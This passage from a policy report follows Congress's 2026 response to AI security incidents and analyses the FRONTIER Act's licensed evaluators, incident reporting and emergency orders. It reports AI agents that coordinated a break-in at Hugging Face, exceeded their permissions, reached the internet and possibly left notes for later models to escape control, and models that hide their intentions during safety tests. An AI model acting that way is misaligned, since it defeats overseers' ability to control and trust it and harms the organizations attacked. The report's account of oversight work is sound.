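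State attorneys general could be more forceful. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), they demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, including any internal complaints about safeguards for model testing. They warned that if a lawsuit followed, a court might penalize the company for failing to preserve evidence.

On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. In the first, he and 18 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings immediately. They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath and independent experts to explain the dangers, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), published by his office.

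The second letter had 29 signers, including Doris Matsui, a co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus. They asked Altman 23 questions and asked OpenAI to publish its logs, the detailed records of what the models had done, by August 24. The questions included when OpenAI first learned of the break-in, how often its models had exceeded their permissions in the past year, whether any had left notes to help later models escape control, and, last, what OpenAI still did not know. The third letter's 22 signers asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for logs and information, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office.

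The signers could ask for testimony but not compel it, because Democrats were in the minority and could not call a hearing or issue subpoenas. The minority's right to a day of hearings with its own witnesses would not have helped, since it applies only once a committee has begun a hearing on the subject. The signers needed Johnson or a Republican chair to act, or enough Republicans on a committee to vote for a subpoena.

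Johnson was unlikely to help. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Johnson had met Altman in June, when Altman urged Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring the government to approve models. Johnson called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" framework to prevent some harms.

### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI a week after the deadline, but neither company released its logs. On September 2, Rep. Greg Casar called both replies insufficient and asked for full answers by September 15, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

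OpenAI mostly referred Casar to published material, including an investigation by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Casar objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. The investigators could examine events only from June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using an improvised message board since May.

Even so, the published reports revealed much more than OpenAI's first announcement. According to Casar's summary, about 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another and some 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but testing continued both times. He listed several questions that OpenAI had still not answered:

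- how often its models had reached the internet without permission
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, as Reuters had reported
- whether it had told the police or any government agency about the incident
- whether it had found every unauthorized action the models took

In his letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not disclosed how often its models had exceeded their limits in the past year. It also had not specified which models, dates and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. Without this information, lawmakers could not judge how likely the company was to have missed other incidents. Casar also doubted that Anthropic would have found the three break-ins without OpenAI's disclosure, which had prompted the search.

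The companies had some reason to withhold the logs. Raw logs can expose a victim's data or show attackers how a break-in worked, and Anthropic had limited the release of transcripts to protect the affected organizations. This objection would be much weaker if a committee demanded the logs in confidence. Casar also asked both companies to guarantee that no such incident would happen again, which no developer could honestly do. But neither problem explains why OpenAI would not say whether it had informed the government.

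### The industry warnings of September

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action.

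Lawmakers disagreed on what to do. Lieu promoted the kill switch bill, while Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, announced that he and Casar would propose a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Others suggested a new select committee. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility.

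Lawmakers also had reason to consider the companies' interests. In late September, Burke asked in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* what AI companies stood to gain from warning about their own products, and reported that they were seeking to shape how governments controlled AI. Gary Marcus had raised this danger of regulatory capture in 2023. The objection is weaker against Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares when he left the company, but his sincerity and former job don't prove the prediction. The summer's incidents gave Congress firmer evidence, though of a much smaller danger.

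### The arguments over new rules

President Trump wanted some guardrails on AI, Stanciuc reported in August, but he warned that too much regulation could hamper American companies competing with China. By mid-September he was calling the danger a hoax and, according to Roll Call, wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves and particularly opposed a moratorium, which he said would end the United States' lead over China. This is a serious objection to the pause that Sanders and Casar wanted, because Chinese developers would not have to observe it. It is a weaker objection to requiring companies to report incidents or maintain a shutdown capability, because they could do both while continuing to develop models.

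Other Republicans accepted a role for Congress but wanted the industry to go first. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. He proposed that companies organize something like the Manhattan Project to work out how to regulate themselves. Congress could then put some of their rules into law and create consequences for breaking them. This would use the companies' expertise but also let them write the first draft of their own regulations.

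Members of both parties wanted binding rules sooner. They included Josh Hawley, who said the administration was right to test models informally but wanted a law to ensure the tests continued. Moran cosponsored the kill switch bill but also argued that the country needed AI to flourish. In July, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside safety reviews of the most powerful systems.

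Several of these lawmakers wrote to House leaders on September 16. Trahan and Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who helps lead the AI caucus, organized the letter, which seven Democrats and three Republicans signed. The other signers included Lieu, Obernolte and the Republicans Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. They called the incidents "warning shots" and urged the leaders to act before a true catastrophe, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), published by Trahan's office.

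Casar had mainly asked for information, but this group asked the leaders to advance legislation. The group argued that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan AI bills and that others were ready for committees to consider. But the letter arrived in the House's last scheduled week before a six-week recess, and Solender had found many Democrats already treating AI as an issue for 2027 if they won a majority.

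### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

On September 30 Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He chaired a subcommittee of the Senate homeland security committee whose formal subjects are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The five witnesses testified under oath:

- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models
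- Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, who left OpenAI in 2024, partly in protest
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at the cybersecurity company Dragos

None of the witnesses worked for a company that builds frontier models. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it did not receive the invitation until the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. The short notice may explain why Altman did not appear that day, but those meetings could not replace public testimony.

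Hawley could not have subpoenaed Altman alone, because his subcommittee is not one of the two Senate panels whose chairs have that power. He would have needed support from others, such as Andy Kim of New Jersey, the panel's senior Democrat. Kim also doubted that voluntary commitments were enough, so the two could conceivably have agreed.

Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn warned that models increasingly recognize safety tests and may hide their intentions. Testers who see only a finished model would miss problems that occur earlier, as OpenAI's problems did. Hobbhahn's organization does this kind of work and could benefit from the requirement. He also wanted developers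 to keep readable records of their models' reasoning.

Kokotajlo wanted developers to be required to disclose incident logs to third parties, which would have addressed the main failure of Casar's letters. He also wanted them to disclose how much computing power they used to control AI compared with improving it. He suggested that Congress might limit the resources they devote to improvement, and argued that this could slow China's progress too. Whether it would depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American advances. Republican members Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa emphasized the need to keep up with China.

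Ohm focused on who should pay for the damage. He thought consumer protection law and ordinary state liability law could already support some lawsuits. Criminal law is harder to apply, because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a test that lawmakers wrote for people. He suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to let consumers sue if an AI agent carried out a cyberattack. He also proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, which would make developers and users of AI agents pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

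Hawley had announced his own liability plan the day before. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, intended to introduce the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call, the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. Hawley compared AI agents to other dangerous products and opposed the industry's request for an antitrust exemption.

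The summer's incidents show how much the choice of legal standard would matter. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was reckless because it continued testing after two security alerts. Anthropic did not know that its test had an internet connection, so its conduct looks more like carelessness and might fall outside Hawley's plan. Ohm's strict liability proposal would not have applied to either company, because neither reported any injuries or deaths.

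Liability would have another advantage for lawmakers, because people who sue can ask a court to make a company release documents it has refused to give Congress. But liability would apply only after the harm had happened. At the hearing, Richard Blumenthal instead promoted government testing, through the bill he and Hawley had introduced in 2025.

### After the November report on unreleased models

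*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and their number doesn't show how common these views were.

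OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not address that risk. The kill switch bill covers companies that offer their systems to others, so it also may not apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

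Several senators called for action within a day or so. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, demanded safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Sanders repeated his call for a pause. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off the subject until the next year, as members of his party had suggested in September.

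These public statements placed no duty on the companies. As of early December, Congress had not enacted the kill switch bill or any other binding rules in response to the incidents.

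## The FRONTIER Act and its plan for licensed private evaluators

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require the largest AI developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. Obernolte and his main partner, Lori Trahan, would have the government supervise private evaluators, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a federal department to run the tests.

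### From the June draft to the July bill

The plan first appeared in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft the two released on June 4. Its part on frontier AI already defined IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

For three years, the draft would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. These included a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

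House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

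The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier part and narrowing the preemption. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined them on the new bill. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Peters said he had backed the first draft to develop a better bill.

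Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he saw remaining flaws and expected it to be hard to pass. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that leaves out the bill's opponents. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that had opposed the Hawley-Blumenthal program, supported the bill because private evaluators could adapt faster than fixed rules.

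### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any substantial later training. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous 36 months, and it moves to a higher tier only if it meets the thresholds for both.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
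| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain an IVO |

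Suppose a developer has earned $4 billion over 36 months and spent $12 billion on AI. It has spent enough for the top tier but not earned enough, so it is a large developer and needs an annual audit but no IVO. A young company could easily be in this position, because investors can pay for a very powerful model before customers do.

The developer's tier could change on the first day of any month. If its 36-month revenue had risen to $5.1 billion by March 1, it would have until May 30 to retain an IVO, assuming the licensing system was already well established.

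A developer must add its affiliates' revenue and spending to its own, which prevents a rich company from avoiding the top tier by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, may exclude a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. The sponsors probably didn't intend that, and a markup could correct it.

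### What developers would have to publish and report

Large developers would have to publish a "frontier AI framework", their written rules for managing catastrophic risk. The framework would have to cover how the developer decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or to use internally, how it protects the model's weights, and how it responds to incidents. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

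The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
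- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Discrimination, false statements and privacy violations, which made up most of the tasks at DEF CON in 2023, fall outside this definition.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released or substantially changed a model. The report would describe the model's intended uses and any assessment of its catastrophic risks. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to explain each redaction and send the government a complete copy.

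Developers would also have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary. There are four kinds: unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four require no harm. The 72 hours would begin when a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which would make it harder for a company to argue that it wasn't yet aware of a problem. If lives were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

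The reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could request them, but Congress would get only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2028.

Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This would give the government some information about models that a company has decided not to release.

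A developer that broke these rules could owe a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill sets no minimum fine, so its deterrent effect would depend on the government and the courts.

### The audit and the IVO assessment

The bill provides for two outside reviews. They answer different questions.

| | Annual audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
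| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Who does it | A competent third party, with no license required | An organization licensed by the Under Secretary |
| How often | Once a year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |

Suppose a company's framework allows it to release any model that solves fewer than 80 percent of a set of hacking problems. A new model solves 75 percent, and the company releases it. An auditor would confirm that the company ran the test and obeyed its own rule.

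An IVO would ask whether the problems were hard enough, whether the model might have hidden its abilities, and whether 80 percent was a safe limit. It might conclude that the company should have added safeguards at 50 percent. The company could therefore fail the IVO's assessment even if it passed its audit.

The developer with $4 billion in revenue would face only the audit. Its framework would have to describe how it uses a third party to assess its risks and safeguards, but the company could choose an unlicensed reviewer.

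### How an IVO would work

An organization that wanted a license would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary could also consult panels of experts on particular dangers.

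An IVO would have a right to "timely access upon request" to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and to any other information it reasonably needed. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules that were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any important restriction in its report.

The bill doesn't expressly require an IVO to test a model. An IVO's plan must list the benchmarks and technologies it would use, which suggests the sponsors expect tests. But an assessment could consist mostly of interviews and document reviews unless the Under Secretary's rules required more.

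An IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If the report arrived on March 1, the next steps would be:

1. By March 15, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
2. Within seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. By March 31, the developer sends that opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary. It also publishes a summary of the original report and a redacted copy.

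The IVO would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days if new information invalidated its conclusions. It would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act has a significant gap below that level of danger, because it requires a developer to respond to recommended corrections but doesn't clearly require it to make them. A developer could reject every recommendation, receive an opinion that its safeguards were inadequate, and keep selling the model. The Under Secretary could order another assessment but couldn't order the developer to make the corrections.

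### Do developers hire their own judges?

The most obvious objection to this system is that a very large developer would choose its own IVO. The bill doesn't specify who pays, but presumably the developer would. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers likewise paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed.

The pressure could be worse in AI because IVOs would have so few customers. An IVO with two clients, each paying $20 million a year, would lose half its income if one left after a critical report. The bill doesn't stop developers from switching IVOs after such a report or require them to explain why.

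The bill partly addresses this problem by requiring the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules on IVOs' funding, staff and leadership that ensure "adequate independence" from the AI industry. These rules could limit how much income an IVO gets from one client, or how soon a client may replace it, but the bill requires neither limit. The bill is more specific about the annual audit, where neither side may have a financial interest in the other and payment cannot depend on the result.

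The threat of losing its license would give an IVO another reason to be honest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if the IVO lost its independence, used obsolete methods or seriously departed from its plan. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to carry out.

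This exception gives IVOs a reason to issue warnings, because an IVO that reported a serious weakness could keep its license even if the developer ignored the warning. But it might lead cautious IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

Revocation would work only if somebody discovered a lenient assessment. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO could overlook serious problems for years before anything went wrong. The Under Secretary could best catch this by requiring an extra assessment to check earlier findings. The bill appears to let the Under Secretary obtain it from a different IVO, which would have less reason to defend the first one's work.

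The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. Congress could learn from these reports that developers were favoring lenient evaluators, but the office could not revoke a license or change the rules. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, perhaps before any IVO had completed a required assessment.

Supporters expect competition to improve the evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants a market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But competition would reward rigor only if the developers hiring the evaluators wanted it. A developer might prefer a strict IVO to reassure its customers, or a quick and agreeable one to avoid delaying a release.

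The bill also protects IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not win if the IVO had followed the rules. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO at all. Some protection may be necessary, because few firms would accept the risk of paying for a catastrophe. But this much protection leaves the license as almost the only way to hold IVOs accountable.

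Together, these safeguards are stronger than those in an ordinary consulting contract, but most depend on a diligent Under Secretary. None removes the developer's power to choose its evaluator, which is the source of the problem.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risks

An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

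Every powerful model carries some risk, so an evaluator that ignored the benefits might never approve one. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks. But a simple calculation of this kind could permit very large risks.

Suppose a model would produce $100 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 500,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1 percent of 500,000, or 5,000. If the evaluator values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $50 billion. That is half the benefits, so the model would be acceptable on this calculation.

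The bill doesn't require an IVO to put a price on lives or to rely on expected values. The Under Secretary's rules could give extra weight to the largest disasters or set a maximum probability. Without such rules, two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The developer would also have the best information about a model's benefits and a strong reason to exaggerate them.

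The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release dangerous models, which they have a financial interest in releasing. ARI is right that developers decide, since no official or IVO has to approve a release. But an IVO would later judge a very large developer's reasoning. The objection is stronger for middle-tier developers, because the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework.

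The comparison resembles the one Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023, but without his outside review before a wide release.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. Franklin argued that the bill should focus on a handful of companies and spare smaller ones unnecessary red tape. The ban on lowering the thresholds would give those smaller companies some assurance that an official would not extend the rules to them later. The power to raise them would let the government exempt ordinary models if training with 10^26 operations became cheap and common.

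But the computing power needed for a given ability tends to fall. If it falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer that had trained only the newer model would fall outside the bill altogether, however much it earned.

The leading developers would probably remain covered, because they keep training larger models. The bill would be more likely to miss companies that reproduced dangerous abilities cheaply a year or two later. It requires the Under Secretary to consider efficiency improvements when setting the thresholds, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower a threshold in response.

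### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover developers in all three tiers. An order would also normally apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its output.

In an emergency the Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a written finding. The developer would ordinarily get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary served an order on March 1 and the developer used all the time available to it, events would proceed as follows:

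- By March 11, the developer asks for a hearing.
- By April 10, the Secretary holds the hearing and decides. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- On April 15, after 45 days, the provisional order expires.

The Secretary might then have only five days to issue a final order. That order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the government could not repeat the provisional order on the same facts.

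During those 45 days, courts could normally hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. This arrangement would let the government act quickly, but a mistaken order could keep a product off the market for six weeks.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Congress would get a copy of each order within three days, unclassified as far as possible. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, with redactions. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't guarantee the public this much information, even about the worst results of its tests.

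The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but the government would lose any faster method it might now have under other laws.

### A new office without a budget

The bill gives nearly all the routine work to the Under Secretary but provides very little for the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, notes that the June draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. The July bill dropped both and does not mention CAISI. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registration.

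The office would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, IVO licenses and changes to models, after allowing the public to comment. It would then have to judge applicants' technical methods, review incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. An understaffed office might license weak IVOs because it could not examine them properly.

### The place left for public red-teaming

The word "red-teaming" appears only once in the FRONTIER Act, in the section that limits state laws. The bill doesn't require developers to open their models to outside volunteers, and it contains no safe harbor for uninvited testers.

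The FRONTIER Act would, however, make a public exercise easier to hold than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Under the Act, giving a model to outsiders mainly to evaluate it would not count as deployment, so a developer could bring an unreleased model to an event like DEF CON without first publishing its report on the model.

An IVO could also organize a public exercise as part of an assessment, if its plan allowed it. Making volunteers responsible for part of the assessment would be harder, because subcontractors must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the IVO. Few of the students who took part in 2023 could have met those rules.

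Members of the public could report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports, but only "may" review the public's. Most discoveries at public red-teaming events would not qualify as critical safety incidents. A volunteer who found that a chatbot gave false voting advice could write to the developer through the contact channel that each model report must include, but the developer would not have to answer.

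The same reporting channel would be open to a developer's employees. The bill gives them no protection against dismissal for using it.

### The dispute over state laws

By the summer of 2026, three states had passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws and finds that they all emphasize transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises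 the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

President Trump had already tried to restrain state regulation. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. He also asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so he needed the courts or Congress.

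The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and assessments of those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws on subjects such as privacy and civil rights. The preemption is much narrower than in the June draft, but the June version would have ended after three years. ARI objects that the July version has no end date.

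The word "new" could cause a dispute, because California might argue that its requirements were in force before the federal law and so are not new. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. If the sponsors want to displace existing laws, they would do better to say so in the bill.

Obernolte and Peters argue that developers need one national standard instead of differing state rules. The argument is reasonable for incident reports, because a company responding to a break-in should not have to work out several deadlines and definitions at once. The federal bill is also stricter than the state laws in some respects. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, and state attorneys general could help enforce it.

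But a single standard would release some companies from duties they have now. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. New York would require it to publish a framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would not have spent enough to count as a large developer, so it would need neither a framework nor an audit.

The bill also has a timing problem, because its preemption section has no delayed starting date. If the bill had become law on January 2, 2027, the state rules could have lapsed that day, while the Under Secretary would have had until July to set up incident reporting and developers until January 2028 to publish frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. That would avoid a gap at the start and still eventually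 leave a single standard.

Preemption would also end some useful experiments. Illinois plans to require audits before the federal government has any experience with them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out its law could influence regulation elsewhere. If Congress displaced these laws permanently, it would have less evidence about which kinds of oversight work.

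### Containment and the November proposals

In August, Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, sought to add rules on containing AI models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He was responding to OpenAI's break-in and wanted a markup in September. The July text would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape as a loss of control, but it does not directly require developers to isolate a test environment from the internet. Containment rules could therefore help prevent an incident rather than only reveal it. The sponsors were still working on changes in November.

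On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions respond to several of the main criticisms:

- Evaluators would have guaranteed access to developers.
- The government would assign an evaluator to each developer.
- The government could order developers to correct problems.
- States could keep laws that were stronger than the federal rules.

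If the government assigned evaluators, developers could no longer reward a lenient one with more work. But officials could misuse this power, for example by assigning a weak evaluator to a politically favored company, so the bill would need a neutral method of assignment, such as random selection from the qualified IVOs. Corrective orders would provide a step between an IVO's recommendation and an emergency shutdown.

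Keeping stronger state laws would be a bigger political change, because it would give up the uniform standard that Obernolte and Peters used to promote the bill. Companies would have less reason to support a law that added federal duties without removing state ones.

On the same day, Don Beyer published an outline of another bill with the California Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. It would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

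In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy wanted "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, while leaving Utah and other states room for their own safeguards. Her support shows that at least one Republican was willing to back federal rules without broad preemption. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

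The two proposals now overlap so much that their sponsors could probably combine them. Congress had passed neither by early December, and the sponsors had little time left before this Congress ended.

### The access that developers already give

Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI began voluntarily giving outside evaluators some of this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

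OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. With four evaluators, it is more likely that one will notice what the others miss. But if each sees only its own part of the company, all four may miss a problem that spans several parts. Anthropic's arrangement gives one group a wider view but depends more on that group's judgment.

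Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that testing the finished model would not reveal, such as whether staff ignored a warning. Both programs could therefore be a useful example for IVOs. They also began before any federal law required them, without the long wait for licensing rules.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because examiners work for a government that can force a bank to let them in and fix the problems they find. METR's staff have neither power. Under the July bill, an IVO would have a legal right to information and would report directly to the government. The Under Secretary could also review a developer's redactions, whereas the companies' agreements mostly let the companies decide what to redact.

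A company that voluntarily gives evaluators access may still not support strong compulsory rules. On October 16, a day after Anthropic's announcement, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Without a law, Anthropic and OpenAI can narrow their evaluators' access when the agreements allow it, and other developers don't have to admit evaluators at all.

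## The proposal for a Senate select committee on AI

Three of the bills before Congress in 2026 would each put frontier AI under a different department: Energy in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Commerce in the FRONTIER Act, and Homeland Security in the kill switch bill. No single committee has clear authority over all three plans.

On November 19, 2026, John Hickenlooper, the Colorado Democrat behind the VET AI Act, suggested that the Senate consider a select committee on AI. Some other Democrats preferred a joint committee of both chambers, and others wanted to leave the work to existing committees.

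### How Congress divides AI among its committees

House and Senate rules assign subjects to committees, but neither chamber lists AI as a separate subject. The table shows the main committees that can claim jurisdiction over part of it.

| Part of AI policy | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial products and consumer protection | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Energy and Commerce |
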